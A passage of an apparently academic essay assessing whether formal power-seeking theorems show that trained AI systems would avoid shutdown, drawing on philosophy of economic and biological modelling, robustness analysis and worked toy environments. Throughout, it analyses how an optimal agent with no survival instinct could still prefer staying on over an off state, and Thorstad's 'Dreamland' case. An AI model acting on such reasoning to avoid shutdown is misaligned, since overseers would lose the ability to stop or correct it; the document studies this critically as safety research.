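In the economist George Akerlof's 1970 model of the used-car market, owners know the quality of their own cars, while buyers know only the average quality of the cars on sale. Every car is worth 50% more to a buyer than to its owner, so every car ought to change hands. Suppose the values owners place on their cars are spread evenly between £0 and £2,000. At a price of £1,000, only owners who value their cars at less than that will sell. The average car on sale is then worth £500 to its owner and £750 to a buyer, so nobody will pay £1,000. At a lower price, more owners keep their cars and the average value falls in proportion, so no cars sell at any price. If owners also know only the average quality, a car is worth £1,000 on average to its owner and £1,500 to a buyer, and trade goes ahead.

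In *Credible Worlds*, the economist Robert Sugden (2000) asks what Akerlof's model has to do with real cars. The proof covers two types of trader who don't mind risk, and cars that differ only in quality. Akerlof wanted readers to consider a much more general claim, roughly that trade shrinks in any market as the gap in information grows. That claim doesn't follow from the proof, and adding all the model's assumptions to it as conditions only restates the theorem, which has no empirical content. Anyone who applies the model to a real market is inferring inductively from a case they have worked through to one they haven't.

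The same gap separates the 2021 theorem from claims about trained neural networks, and checking the proof again won't close it.

### Isolating a cause

In *The vanity of rigour in economics*, the philosopher Nancy Cartwright (2007) thinks critics often fault economists unfairly for unrealistic assumptions. She compares a good economic model to Galileo's experiments, in which he rolled balls down a plane he had made as smooth as he could. Real slopes have friction, but the smooth plane let him see what gravity does by itself. Gravity pulls a ball in the same way on a rough slope, so what he learned applies there too.

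Her defence covers only assumptions that remove other influences, but many economic models need assumptions of a different kind. In *If no capacities then no credible worlds. But can models reveal capacities?*, Cartwright (2009) argues that economics has very few basic principles, so economists must add a lot of structure before they can derive anything interesting. In an Oxford lecture, *Is Economics Queen of the Social Sciences?*, Cartwright (2025) connects this need for added structure with the discipline's ideal of exactness, under which economists should derive behaviour from strict maximisation and may not argue from examples.

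Akerlof's model shows how much the added structure can matter, because the complete collapse of trade depends on a number he chose. He made a car worth one and a half times as much to a buyer as to its owner. Suppose it is worth two and a half times as much instead. At £2,000 every owner is willing to sell, and the average car is worth £2,500 to a buyer, so all the cars are sold even though buyers still can't tell good from bad. Ignorance still makes trade harder, because it takes £2,000 to bring every car to market instead of £1,000.

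Cartwright warns against extending a conclusion to situations known to differ in relevant respects. In economic models, she says, the unrealistic structure is plainly relevant to the conclusion, so applying that conclusion to the real world looks like "a bad bet". In *The Limits of Exact Science, from Economics to Physics*, she also argues about exact science in general that where people can expect exact order depends on where they can fit their models. One of her cases is an economic model of how people lose skills while unemployed.

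Within its own setting, the 2021 theorem isolates the effect of the number of options. In the small shutdown environment, a modeller can add states behind the hub and change nothing else. The share of arrangements that favour continuing then rises, and this rise must come from the number of options.

Some of its idealisations also look like Galileo's smooth plane. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Models in Science* describes Ronald Laymon's condition that as a real system gets closer to the ideal, its behaviour must get closer to the ideal system's behaviour. The assumption of far-sightedness meets this condition, because the chance of continuing in the small environment rises smoothly towards three quarters as the discount rate approaches 1. The assumption of optimality meets it less reliably, because an agent that is very good but not optimal might never find the convoluted route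 to godhood in Turner's example.

Giving equal weight to every rearrangement of a goal is harder to defend as a simplification like removing friction. When Galileo removed friction, gravity remained, but a modeller who removes training has nothing left to give the system a goal and must supply one. Equal weighting is therefore an added assumption, even if it also removes any push that training might give towards or away from shutdown. The conclusion depends on this assumption, because uneven weights can make shutdown the more likely choice.

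Galileo's lesson also carried over because gravity makes the same contribution whatever else is acting on the ball. John Stuart Mill thought social causes always combine this way, each adding its own effect to the total, but Sugden finds his argument quite inadequate. Extra options don't seem to add a fixed effect like this. Whether they make a system less willing to shut down depends on what the system has learned, so their effect under equal weights can't simply be added to the effect of training.

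### Schelling's city and credible worlds

Sugden doesn't think modellers always isolate causes. His favourite example is the economist Thomas Schelling's model of segregation, in which dimes and pennies stand for two groups of people on an eight-by-eight board with some empty squares. A coin is content if at least a third of its neighbours, including diagonal ones, are of its own kind. Anyone can run the model by repeatedly moving discontented coins, each to the nearest empty square where it would be content, until every coin is content.

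A coin stays where it is if at least a third of its neighbours are of its own kind, and otherwise it moves. A dime surrounded by three dimes and five pennies therefore stays. If one of those three dimes moves away and leaves an empty square, only two of the remaining seven neighbours are dimes, so this dime moves too. Its move lowers the share of dimes around the dimes it leaves behind and raises the share around its new square, which may cause some pennies there to move. The coins tend to end up in sharply separated areas, although the rule lets a coin stay with twice as many neighbours of the other kind as of its own. Sugden ran the model on a computer and got the same result.

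Schelling invented this board, and nobody could arrive at it by removing details from a real city such as Norwich. Sugden thinks we can still learn about real cities from it, much as we learn about one real city from others. Someone who has seen segregation in Baltimore, Detroit and Buffalo will expect it in Cleveland, because they assume similar forces are at work there. An imaginary city can support the same kind of inference if it is credible, meaning that it could have been real given what we know about how the world works. Similarly, biologists study evolution in fruit flies, which aren't simplified humans, because they believe that some of the same mechanisms operate in both species.

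Sugden admits that he can't fully define credibility, and he explains it partly by comparing models to novels. Readers of a realistic novel accept invented events but object when somebody acts out of character. A model's assumptions should likewise fit together, and they should fit what we know about real causes. Schelling prepared his readers by describing a cafeteria at a baseball training camp. Players there were happy to sit at mixed tables but felt self-conscious about being the seventh at a table with six players of the other colour, a feeling most people can recognise.

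The theorem's environment becomes less credible when someone reads the share of an orbit as a probability. That reading assumes a system that is extremely good at getting what it wants, but whose goal could just as easily have been any rearrangement of itself. The process that made the system so capable, presumably a great deal of training, would then have had no influence on its goal. The theorem itself doesn't need this assumption, because it only counts reward functions.

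Schelling was also explaining something already observed. American cities are segregated, and the boundaries between their areas shift over time while the segregation remains. The same things happen on the board, so it is reasonable to suspect that the same causes are at work. Sugden distinguishes this reasoning from prediction, where we know that the cause operates in the real world and infer an effect that we haven't yet seen. Turner and colleagues were in a weaker position than Schelling because they were writing about hypothetical systems. They had no observed resistance to support their model, as segregated cities support Schelling's.

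Some models aren't meant to support either kind of inference. Modellers may only want to explore how their concepts relate, and Sugden later accepted that many of them see their work this way. He also came to regret having called Akerlof's and Schelling's strategies clearly realist. *Good and bad justifications of analytical modelling* (Sugden 2023) discusses models that yield no substantive empirical conclusions. The 2021 paper's example of an optimal agent that turns down the state with more POWER is valuable in this way. It corrects the natural mistake of thinking that optimal agents always choose the state with more POWER, and the correction would hold even if no trained system resembled the agent.

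### Overturning a belief about what is possible

The philosopher Till Grüne-Yanoff thinks we can learn even from what he calls minimal models, which don't resemble the world, obey its laws or isolate any of its causes. He argues that a credible model presents a relevant possibility, and that considering it can change how confident we should be that something is impossible or necessary. In *Appraising Models Nonrepresentationally*, he distinguishes five kinds of learning from models of merely possible processes, with examples from economics, biology, psychology and sociology.

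In Schelling's checkerboard model, the standard illustration, sharp segregation arises without deliberate policy or a strong wish to live apart. Many people had believed that one of the two was necessary. Anyone who accepts the model as a credible possibility should become less confident of that. But they have learned nothing about why Chicago is segregated, and deliberate policy might still be the whole explanation there.

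The philosopher Roberto Fumagalli, in *Minimal Models, Minimal Results*, denies that strictly minimal models can do even this much. The dispute involves two senses of "possible". Something is epistemically possible if nothing we know rules it out, and objectively possible if the world really could be that way. Grüne-Yanoff and the philosopher Ylwa Sjölin Wirling argue that distinguishing these senses removes the disagreement, and that minimal models can support claims about what is objectively possible. Fumagalli replies that such models can't support those claims by themselves. He allows that highly idealised models can teach us about possibilities, but thinks we should abandon the strictest definition of a minimal model.

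Fumagalli seems to be right, but his point does little to weaken Schelling's argument. We can learn about cities from coins on a board only because we already know that people notice their neighbours, mind being outnumbered and sometimes move house. Relying on that knowledge means the model is no longer minimal, but it still refutes the old belief.

The belief about AI closest to the one Schelling attacked is that a machine would resist shutdown only if someone gave it a survival instinct. The small environment contains a counterexample. Suppose the three states behind the hub are sorting the post (worth 0.9 to the agent), watering a garden (0.4) and counting sheep (0.2), and being off is worth 0.6. This agent has no survival instinct, since it would rather be off than do two of the three jobs. If it is far-sighted, its optimal policy is still to continue rather than shut down, because it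 can then sort the post, which it values more than being off.

A single reward function is enough to refute the claim that a survival instinct is necessary. The theorem matters if the sceptic then says that only bizarre goals would have this effect. Most rearrangements of these four values do have it, though that doesn't show how common such goals are among those that developers instil.

Part of Fumagalli's demand for information about the target is easy to meet here. Schelling couldn't build his city, but anyone can write a program that computes the best policy for this environment, and a computer running it is a real machine with no survival instinct. However, the program avoids only a state labelled "off" and does nothing to stop anyone from unplugging the computer. To show that a deployed AI system could resist real shutdown for the same reason, someone would have to establish that it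 can recognise shutdown as a result of its choices, compare it with other results and act to prevent it. Engineers can investigate each of these abilities in a particular system without estimating how likely any goal is.

A weaker form of the belief is that resistance without a survival instinct is possible but too unlikely to worry about. A counterexample rules out a probability of zero, but it doesn't establish whether the probability is one in ten or one in a million.

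### How something could happen and how it does

*Understanding (With) Toy Models* (Reutlinger, Hangleiter and Hartmann, 2016) distinguishes understanding how something could happen from understanding how it actually happens. Both require a scientist to be able to grasp an explanation, but the second also requires the explanation to be at least approximately true. Very simple models are false if taken literally, so the question is whether their false assumptions can be justified.

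Learning about the world from a simplified model is easiest when the model belongs to a well-confirmed theory. A model of the solar system containing only the Sun and one planet leaves out a great deal, but an astronomer can use Newton's mechanics to add the other planets and calculate how much they change the orbit. Reutlinger and colleagues suggest that Ronald Fisher's model of the sex ratio may belong to Darwinian theory in the same way. Suppose a population has 100 males and 200 females, who together produce 600 young. Each has one father and one mother, so males average six offspring and females three. Parents who produce more sons will therefore have more grandchildren, and inherited tendencies to do so will spread until the numbers even out. Biologists have good independent evidence that natural selection works, and they can use the theory to help work out what happens when one of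 Fisher's simplifications fails.

Other toy models have no such theory behind them. One model of income, by the physicists Adrian Drăgulescu and Victor Yakovenko, treats people like colliding gas molecules. Two people chosen at random pool their money and divide it at random. If they start with £30 and £70, and the first person's share is a fifth, that person leaves with £20 and the other with £80. After many such meetings, the distribution of money shares important features with the income distributions in many real economies. But the physics that inspired the model is well confirmed for gases and not for people. Reutlinger and colleagues conclude that this model and Schelling's explain only how the patterns they produce could arise. They don't claim that every toy model without a supporting theory is limited in this way.

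The 2021 theorem seems to belong with the income model. The mathematics of Markov decision processes is well established, and it describes programs that plan by computing optimal policies. But nobody has a comparably well-confirmed theory of which goals training produces, and Ngo objected that trained networks may not resemble optimal policies. Reutlinger and colleagues consider two ways to defend a false assumption without removing it. One is to show that the omitted factors make no difference, which fails here because training is an omitted factor and does make a difference. The other is to treat the model as a description of what a system would do if nothing interfered. That requires a rule for combining this tendency with the factors that do interfere, and no such rule exists for goals and training.

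Understanding how something could happen can still help people find out how it does happen. Researchers improved the income model by letting people save part of their money rather than pool it all, and the new version fitted income data better. Turner and others similarly improved the 2021 theorem by weakening its assumptions. Unlike Turner and others, the income researchers could use data to check whether a change was an improvement. The later theorems are more general, but that doesn't necessarily make them more accurate about trained systems.

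More realism can also make a model harder to understand. The sociologist Peter Hedström modeled youth unemployment in Stockholm with 87,924 simulated people and took their characteristics from real demographic data. His model is far more realistic than Schelling's board, but Reutlinger and colleagues doubt that anyone can grasp it. A full simulation of how a large network learns would have the same drawback. The small shutdown environment is useful partly because a reader can work through it by hand.

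The model also suggests a mechanism, in which a system compares being off with the results it could get by staying on, and stays on to get one it ranks higher. This explanation is worth investigating if it is coherent and fits what we know about AI systems. Showing that it is the actual cause of some system's behaviour takes evidence against rival explanations, such as a trained habit of finishing tasks. A system that is weighing outcomes should stop resisting shutdown when staying on offers nothing it ranks above being off, whereas a habit might persist.

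To predict that a real AI system will avoid being shut down, we need to know that it chooses by comparing outcomes and that staying on makes other outcomes available to it. We also need to estimate how often training produces a system that ranks being off above everything else. The theorem doesn't provide that estimate, because it holds whether training produces such systems almost always or almost never.

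## Whether agreement among simplified models is evidence

People who treat the power-seeking theorems as evidence usually point to several models that simplify the world in different ways and still yield much the same conclusion. Scientists in other fields also argue this way, and philosophers have disputed the practice since the early 1990s.

Modellers often can't tell whether a result comes from the essentials of a model or from the simplifications that make it manageable. In 1966 the biologist Richard Levins advised building several models that share a central biological assumption but simplify everything else differently. If the models give similar results, those results probably don't depend on the details of any one model. "Our truth is the intersection of independent lies," he wrote. This method is now called robustness analysis.

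In *Robustness Analysis* (2005), the philosopher Michael Weisberg explains that population biologists have to compare imperfect models with one another because they have no theory as complete as Newton's mechanics to show how much each simplification distorts the answer. AI researchers are in a similar position.

### False models that agree

In *A Critical Assessment of Levins's The Strategy of Model Building*, Orzack and Sober (1993) objected that a result shared by false models need not be true. If a modeller knows that at least one model in a group is true, whatever they all imply must be true. But if every model is false, or nobody knows whether any is true, their agreement guarantees nothing. Modellers are almost always in the second situation, because every model leaves something out.

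Simplified models can all agree on a wrong result. A physicist could build fifty models of a pendulum, with different lengths, weights and starting angles but no friction or air resistance. In all fifty, the pendulum would swing forever, which no real pendulum does. Fifty more models of the same kind wouldn't help, because they would share the assumption that causes the error.

Levins (1993), in *A Response to Orzack and Sober*, replied that Orzack and Sober had missed the structure of his argument. A model is usually partly true and partly false, and he wanted to find out what follows from the true part. Let C be the part that all the models share, and let V1, V2 and so on be the parts that vary. If C and V1 together imply a result R, and C and V2 together also imply R, then C implies R whenever V1 or V2 holds. If the variable parts cover every admissible alternative, C implies R on its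 own. If they cover only some alternatives, a wider range gives more reason to think that C usually implies R. Levins admitted that this would be a dull theorem in mathematics but thought it could be good biology.

He also denied offering a way to learn about nature without observing it. Biologists use observation to choose a plausible C and plausible alternatives, and again to test the predictions. Agreement among the models strongly supports R only if there is good reason to believe C. In the pendulum models, the lack of friction is part of C, so they correctly show what a frictionless pendulum would do.

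### The Volterra principle

Weisberg develops Levins's idea with a model of predators and prey that Alfred Lotka and Vito Volterra devised independently in the 1920s. V is the number of prey, P is the number of predators, and the equations give the rate at which each number changes:

dV/dt = rV − aVP

dP/dt = baVP − mP

Here r is the growth rate of the prey when there are no predators, and m is the death rate of the predators. The number a measures how readily predators catch prey, and b measures how efficiently they turn captured prey into new predators.

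In this model, both populations rise and fall in endless cycles. Their averages over time are the values at which neither population changes, so setting both equations to zero gives an average of r/a predators and m/(ab) prey. The ratio of predators to prey, written ρ (rho), is therefore

ρ = (r/a) ÷ (m/(ab)) = rb/m.

Now suppose a farmer sprays a pesticide that kills both species. It lowers r and raises m, and each change reduces ρ. For example, if r is 1, m is 0.5, a is 0.01 and b is 0.1, there are 100 predators and 500 prey on average. If the pesticide lowers r to 0.8 and raises m to 0.7, there are 80 predators and 700 prey. The poison kills prey too, but predators that die faster need more prey to keep up their numbers, so the average number of prey rises. Biologists call this the Volterra principle.

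The original model assumes that prey would multiply without limit if there were no predators. Weisberg removes this assumption by giving the environment a carrying capacity, K, the largest number of prey it can support:

dV/dt = r(1 − V/K)V − aVP

The ratio becomes

ρ = r(abK − m)/(aKm),

which also falls when r falls or m rises. If K is 2,000 and the other numbers are as before, the pesticide reduces the average number of predators from 75 to 52 and raises the number of prey from 500 to 700. The endless cycles disappear in this version, so they depended on the simplification and the Volterra principle did not. The principle also survives in a more complicated model where predators can eat only so much.

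Weisberg then asks which shared feature of these models produces the result. In all of them, the growth rate of the prey mostly controls the number of predators, and the death rate of the predators mostly controls the number of prey. He concludes that, other things being equal, a general pesticide will increase the prey and reduce the predators in any system with this structure.

He describes the whole procedure in four steps:

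1. Examine a varied group of models to see whether they share a result.
2. Find the common structure that produces the result, and state the link as a conditional claim: other things being equal, if the structure is present, the result will follow.
3. Interpret the mathematics as a description of real things.
4. Change the situation in various ways to see what breaks the link.

Weisberg agrees with Orzack and Sober that comparing models doesn't by itself confirm anything about the world. He thinks the comparison identifies a hypothesis, and that confidence in the hypothesis comes from how well the same kind of mathematics has described similar systems in the past. Ecologists have long used this kind of mathematics, so they can reasonably expect a real population with the right structure to behave as the equations imply. To predict what a particular population will do, they must also show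 that it has that structure and that no other cause will interfere.

### The four steps applied to power-seeking

The 2021 theorem, Turner and Tadepalli's generalisation and Krakovna and Kramar's result about trained agents share a fairly precise conclusion. When the rewards in a goal are rearranged, at least as many arrangements favour the branch with more options as favour the branch with fewer, and often many more do. Tarsney's results about agents with random utilities are closely related.

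Benson-Tilsen and Soares's theorem fits less well. They prove that an agent will take resources from a region it cares little about, and they don't count goals. Their work belongs in the group only if the shared result is as loose as "more options or resources are usually worth having". More models support this looser result, but we can infer less from it about what any agent will do, because an agent could find extra options worth having and still give them up for something it valued more.

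The models behind the more exact result have three features in common:

- The agent's choice follows its goal, so swapping rewards can redirect it.
- The larger branch contains a relabelled copy of the smaller one and some further options.
- The modeller counts every rearrangement of a goal equally.

The pairing of goals in the proofs depends on these features, so they are a good candidate for the common structure.

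Interpreting the theorems as a description of real AI systems gives a conditional claim. Other things being equal, a trained system will probably avoid shutdown if its choices follow its goal, staying on gives it more of the right kind of options, and training was about equally likely to give it any rearrangement of that goal. The ecologists' interpretation is easier to check because V stands for a number of animals, which researchers can count. A rearranged goal is one the system might have had, so counting existing systems doesn't show how likely each rearrangement was. To estimate that, researchers would need to train many systems or understand training well enough to predict its results.

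Researchers have already tried some of the changes that the fourth step requires, and the earlier calculations in the shutdown environment cover others.

| Change to the model | Effect on the result |
|---|---|
| The agent settles for "good enough" | The result survives |
| The agent sees only part of its world | The result survives |
| The goal must fit the agent's behaviour in training | The result survives if shutdown and the alternatives are new to the agent |
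| The agent values features of outcomes, and "off" has no feature of its own | The result can fail, for example if every feature has a negative weight |
| Shutdown ends all rewards, and every reward is negative | The result can reverse |
| The agent obeys a shutdown instruction whatever its goal | The theorems don't apply |
| Training strongly favours goals that rank "off" highest | The agent probably shuts down if this preference outweighs the number of alternatives |

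Houkes, Šešelja and Vaesen (2023), in *Robustness analysis*, point out that failing to establish robustness can be valuable too. Here the failures are especially useful because several correspond to choices that developers can make, such as including shutdown in training or trying to teach a system to comply with a shutdown instruction regardless of what it is doing.

### Why agreeing models are not like agreeing witnesses

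Agreement often seems persuasive because it would be a strange coincidence if everyone had made the same mistake. The philosophers Jaakko Kuorikoski, Aki Lehtinen and Caterina Marchionni used this argument in 2010 as part of their defence of robustness analysis. Margherita Harris argues in *The epistemic value of independent lies* (2021) that this reasoning is misleading.

She imagines weighing herself on several bathroom scales from different manufacturers, all of which show 300 pounds. They could all be broken, but it would be remarkable if different faults had produced the same reading. If she really weighs 300 pounds, the agreement is unremarkable, because her weight causes each scale to show that figure.

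No such process connects a model's result to the world. When several models containing false assumptions all lead to the same result about predators and prey, the modellers' assumptions explain the agreement, even if the result happens to be true of real animals. Similarly, the proofs about power-seeking would be the same even if no AI system ever resisted being switched off.

Kuorikoski and his colleagues also gave a more formal argument, which depends on a kind of independence. They thought that if R is true of the real system, learning that one model yields R should leave people's expectations about the next model roughly unchanged. Harris replies that this can't be right when the models share C. Suppose someone gives each of two models a 50 per cent chance of yielding R. If the models were independent in this sense, the chance that both yield R would be 25 per cent. But after seeing the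 first yield R, this person might reasonably give the second an 80 per cent chance, because it has the same core. The chance that both yield R is then 40 per cent, so their agreement is less surprising.

Harris tries to repair the argument by supposing that people already know that R really depends on C. A success with one model might then make less difference to what they expect from the next. But the models usually share other simplifications, so a success with one still makes a success with the other more likely. The results can also fail to be independent when the simplifications differ. Suppose two models describe the rate at which predators catch prey with different equations, at most one of which can be adequate. A success with one model then gives some reason to think that the other has the wrong equation.

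The power-seeking theorems clearly share an origin. Turner worked on two of them, and Krakovna and Kramar built on his work and used the same method of swapping rewards. Anyone who has followed one proof has good reason to expect the next to succeed, so the theorems' agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among independently developed results would be.

The philosopher Jonah Schupbach's account of robustness doesn't require independence. He asks whether each new test rules out a rival explanation. In 1827, the botanist Robert Brown saw pollen grains jiggling in water, and one possible explanation was a sexual drive in the pollen. But inorganic particles moved the same way, which ruled that out. Other variations ruled out other explanations and left Einstein's, that water molecules were hitting the particles.

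Harris (2025), in *Robustness Reexamined*, accepts that this works for Brownian motion but doubts that it works for most comparisons of models. Molecules can explain why people kept seeing the movement. To explain why several models lead to R, people would have to suppose both that R is true of the real system and that the models are adequate for finding this out, "not by mere luck". She argues that this approach can't confirm R when the models make incompatible assumptions about the system they represent.

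Some of the power-seeking models make incompatible assumptions. In the 2021 model, an agent that has shut down keeps collecting the reward for being off, while in Krakovna and Kramar's model it collects that reward only once. These assumptions can't both be true of the same system.

Dethier, in *The Unity of Robustness*, argues that agreement among models can confirm a hypothesis, and that the strength of this confirmation depends on the same factors as it does for agreement among experiments. Even if that is right, an experimental result is little evidence for a hypothesis if it would have been the same whether or not the hypothesis was true. Agreement among the power-seeking proofs has this problem as evidence of how often trained systems resist shutdown, because the proofs would agree whatever the true rate was.

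Casini and Landes (2022), in *Confirmation by Robustness Analysis*, use probability theory to argue that agreement even among very simple models can be evidence. Their example comes from finance, where large changes in share prices tend to follow one another and extreme changes are more common than a bell curve would suggest. One model reproduces such patterns by treating traders like particles in a fluid that is changing state, and another by letting trading strategies evolve through natural selection. In both, traders differ from one another, whereas standard economic theory treats them as alike. Casini and Landes argue that the two models together can support the hypothesis that differences among traders are necessary for the patterns.

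Economists had already observed the patterns they wanted to explain, as Schelling had with segregated cities, which gave them an advantage over anyone trying to predict power-seeking. Casini and Landes show that agreement among models can confirm a hypothesis under certain conditions, but they don't estimate by how much. They also describe cases where repeating a test gives more support than varying it, because the assumptions that vary aren't independent.

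### What modellers can learn from another proof

There is a more basic problem for any attempt to explain the value of robustness in terms of probability. Brian McLoone joined Orzack and Sober in 2025 to argue that existing accounts treat tautologies as if they were evidence. If the Lotka-Volterra equations imply the Volterra principle, that implication is a logical truth, and standard probability theory gives every logical truth a probability of 1. Learning it can't change the probability of any hypothesis H. If T is the logical truth, then

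P(H given T) = P(H and T) / P(T) = P(H) / 1 = P(H).

A perfect reasoner would already know what every model implies and would learn nothing from seeing the proofs.

In *Inferential rules for confirmatory robustness*, Lehtinen (2026) replies that no modeller is a perfect reasoner. Modellers find out what their assumptions imply by doing the mathematics, and they can reasonably change their minds as a result. He proposes two rules for doing so. If modellers derive R from a new combination of assumptions, they should become more confident that each assumption in it is needed for R. If they derive R without some assumption, they should become less confident that R needs that assumption, or conclude that it doesn't.

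The predator example shows how the rules work together. Suppose biologists first derive the Volterra principle from C and three other assumptions, one of which is that prey can't hide. They might suspect that the principle depends on that assumption. If they then derive it from a model where prey can hide, they can drop that suspicion, and they have more reason to think that C is responsible.

The second rule also prevents people from gaining confidence by adding irrelevant assumptions. Anyone can add "the moon is made of green cheese" to a model that implies R, and the enlarged model will still imply R. Under the first rule alone, that assumption would count as possibly relevant. The second rule removes it because R follows without it.

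Lehtinen applies his rules only when nobody already knows that one of the assumptions implies R by itself, and when the new derivation does without at least one assumption that people thought might be necessary. Modellers gain almost nothing by varying only assumptions they already expected to be irrelevant. They gain most when they had serious doubts about the assumption they remove, and they usually gain less with each further derivation.

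He also distinguishes this increase in confidence from empirical evidence. A new derivation can strengthen the link between C and R without adding any observations. To support a prediction, modellers need observations that bear on the same core. Climate scientists, for example, use the rise in carbon dioxide, together with other assumptions, to derive both past and future warming. If both results depend on the same core, measurements of past temperatures also give the forecast some support, and showing that both results are robust strengthens this support.

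Scientists can also test the link by leaving the rise in carbon dioxide out of climate models. The models then typically can't reproduce the observed warming of about 1 °C. If they could, past temperatures would give less support to the idea that carbon dioxide caused the warming, and to forecasts that depend on that idea. So finding another way to derive a result can reduce the support for a prediction.

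Lehtinen claims that robustness can increase confidence in a conclusion, but not that it makes the conclusion probable, and he says the effect may never be very strong. *Derivational Robustness and Independence* accepts Harris's objection to the independence condition but still defends this smaller gain in confidence. It adds that high confidence would require dealing with every false assumption.

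### Which assumptions the theorems have varied

Philosophers call an unrealistic assumption undischarged if every model in the family so far relies on it. Jay Odenbaugh and Anna Alexandrova argued in 2011 that robustness analysis usually leaves some of a model's unrealistic assumptions undischarged. They concluded that many robust theorems remain doubtful as claims about the world, and that the method is better for discovering hypotheses than for confirming them.

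One remaining assumption can matter a lot. Harris gives the example of a model that assumes predators can eat an unlimited amount. A theorem that applies only to such predators isn't about any real animal, however many other assumptions modellers vary. Ecologists solved this problem by building models where predators get full.

Some changes to the power-seeking models have been just as worthwhile. In 2022, Turner and Tadepalli showed that the result doesn't depend on agents choosing optimally. Critics had good reason to suspect that it did, because the 2021 theorem assumed optimal choice. By Lehtinen's rules, the new proof should have made people noticeably more confident that the result comes from how choices follow goals. Removing the assumption that the agent sees everything probably taught less, because few of the main objections depended on it and a system doesn't obviously need to see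 its whole world to prefer one outcome to another.

Critics most doubt the assumption that each rearrangement of a goal deserves equal weight. Krakovna and Kramar respond by narrowing the set of goals, but they still assume each remaining goal is equally likely, and Tarsney uses only symmetric distributions over goals. Benson-Tilsen and Soares don't assume symmetry, but they prove a different result under a different condition, so their theorem doesn't show that the counting argument works without equal weighting.

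The theorems also assume, in some form, that something like a goal determines which outcome the agent chooses. Turner and Tadepalli relax this assumption by allowing other parameters, such as the reward developers use in training, but changing the parameter must still change the agent's choice.

Counting equal weighting as part of C, rather than as a simplification, doesn't change what researchers still have to find out. If it is part of C, it is no longer a simplification that modellers have failed to remove. But the theorems then give no reason to think that C is true of trained systems, and people who doubt equal weighting will doubt C. If it is a simplification, modellers have still not removed it.

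Weisberg thinks that if a sufficiently varied set of models share a structure, the real phenomenon very likely has a corresponding structure. This might be reasonable if modellers had started from many different observations and kept finding that they needed the same structure. It is much less convincing for power-seeking, because researchers already knew the arguments about survival and resources and deliberately built environments in which those arguments could apply.

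Proving the exact result again would also add little. Turner and Tadepalli's general theorem already shows that any way of choosing that meets its conditions will produce the count. Levins wanted to compare models when nobody could prove in general that C implies R. Turner and Tadepalli have proved this for the count, so Lehtinen's first condition no longer holds there. Another example with the same structure would illustrate the theorem without making it more certain.

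Krakovna and Kramar's work is still valuable because it shows how some of the symmetry could survive training, which makes it a little more believable that a real system could have the common structure. Extending this work by finding out how training affects goals in unfamiliar situations would be more useful than proving the counting result for another kind of agent.

### From the conditional claim to a prediction

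A calculation with invented numbers shows how much a stronger link between C and R could change a prediction. Let C now mean that a particular AI system and its situation have the common structure, and let R mean that the system avoids shutdown. R can happen without C, since a system might keep working out of habit, for example. The probability of R is therefore

P(R) = P(C) × P(R given C) + P(not C) × P(R given not C).

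Suppose that P(C) is 0.2 and P(R given not C) is 0.3. Suppose also that P(R given C) is 0.6, because the theorems allow for exceptions and other causes might interfere. Then

P(R) = 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.36.

Now suppose that new theorems make people much more confident in the link and raise P(R given C) to 0.9. The answer becomes

P(R) = 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.42.

This assumption is generous about what proofs can do, because Lehtinen's rules concern how confident modellers should be that R depends on C in their models. That confidence may not carry over fully to the probability that a real system with C will behave in a certain way. Even under this assumption, raising the probability of R given C by 30 percentage points raises P(R) by only 6 points, because the probability of C is only one in five. If R were certain given C, P(R) would still be only 0.44.

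Evidence that the system has the structure can make a bigger difference, as the table shows for the same value of P(R given not C).

| P(C) | P(R) if P(R given C) is 0.6 | P(R) if P(R given C) is 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.36 | 0.42 |
| 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.60 |
| 0.8 | 0.54 | 0.78 |

Each kind of progress also increases the effect of the other. Raising P(C) from 0.2 to 0.8 adds 18 percentage points to the prediction with the weaker link and 36 with the stronger one. Someone who already thinks that most advanced systems have the structure therefore has good reason to care about a theorem that strengthens the link.

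With a stronger link, seeing a system avoid shutdown would also be better evidence for C. If P(C) starts at 0.2, then by Bayes' rule the observation raises it to 0.12/0.36, or about 33 per cent, with the weaker link, and to 0.18/0.42, or about 43 per cent, with the stronger one. In both cases, the system would still probably lack the structure that the theorems describe.

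## Which features of the environment must carry over

The theorems require that the agent's options if it stays on include a relabelled copy of its options after shutdown, plus something more. In a small diagram, anyone can check this by counting. A real deployment has no ready-made diagram, so someone has to decide what counts as a separate state, which actions the system can undo and how much depends on chance. Any of these decisions can change whether the condition holds, even for someone who accepts everything the theorems assume about goals.

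### Nine ways to be off

In the four-outcome example, a far-sighted agent continues to A, B or C, instead of shutting down, under three quarters of the arrangements. If the machine has nine standby modes, and the agent chooses which one to enter when it shuts down, there are twelve end states. The highest reward then belongs to a standby mode in nine twelfths of the arrangements, so three quarters of them favour shutting down. The theorem still applies, but with the two branches swapped, even though A, B and C have not changed.

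The agent has to be able to choose the mode. If it can only press "off", and chance then picks one of the nine modes with equal probability, shutting down is worth the average of nine rewards, while continuing is worth the best of three. With rewards drawn independently and uniformly from 0 to 1, continuing is better in 31 cases out of 36, or about 86 per cent. The extra modes make shutdown less attractive than it would be with a single off state, because an average of nine rewards is rarely high.

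The agent must also value the standby modes differently. If it is indifferent between all nine, they count as one. More generally, if the agent assigns separate values to k standby modes and j results of continuing, the share of arrangements that favour continuing is j/(j + k).

| Standby modes the agent values separately | Share favouring continuing, with 3 other results | With 30 other results |
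|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 97% |
| 3 | 50% | 91% |
| 9 | 25% | 77% |

So a modeller applying the theorem should count only the physical differences between states that the agent can bring about and cares about.

### Dreamland

Thorstad raises an objection of this kind. In the environment with two rooms and a shutdown state, he replaces the shutdown state with a network he calls Dreamland. The agent can move from any state in Dreamland to any other in one step, but can never leave. If the agent can also stay where it is, three such states are enough to contain a copy of either room. The copy matches the room step for step, so for most reward functions, in the theorem's sense, Dreamland is at least as good a choice as either room at every discount rate. Its states could be harmless processes inside the machine, such as counting, so developers who couldn't get a system to shut down might still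 get it to enter Dreamland.

Thorstad thinks this leaves defenders of the theorem with a dilemma. They can accept that most agents would enter Dreamland, but then the threat isn't durable, because developers could remove it by teaching their systems about Dreamland. Or they can reply that a sophisticated agent would notice that the dream states are much alike and value them similarly. Thorstad has considerable sympathy for that reply. But if an agent treats a large network of states as it would treat a single off state, we can't infer much about its behaviour from the modeller's choice to represent shutdown as a single state.

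The first option would be less convenient for developers than he suggests. The count that implies agents would enter Dreamland when someone wants them to stop also implies they would enter it when nobody does. Developers want a system that works until they stop it, and this one would stop working at the first opportunity. They could lock Dreamland until they needed it, but most goals would then favour getting someone to unlock it.

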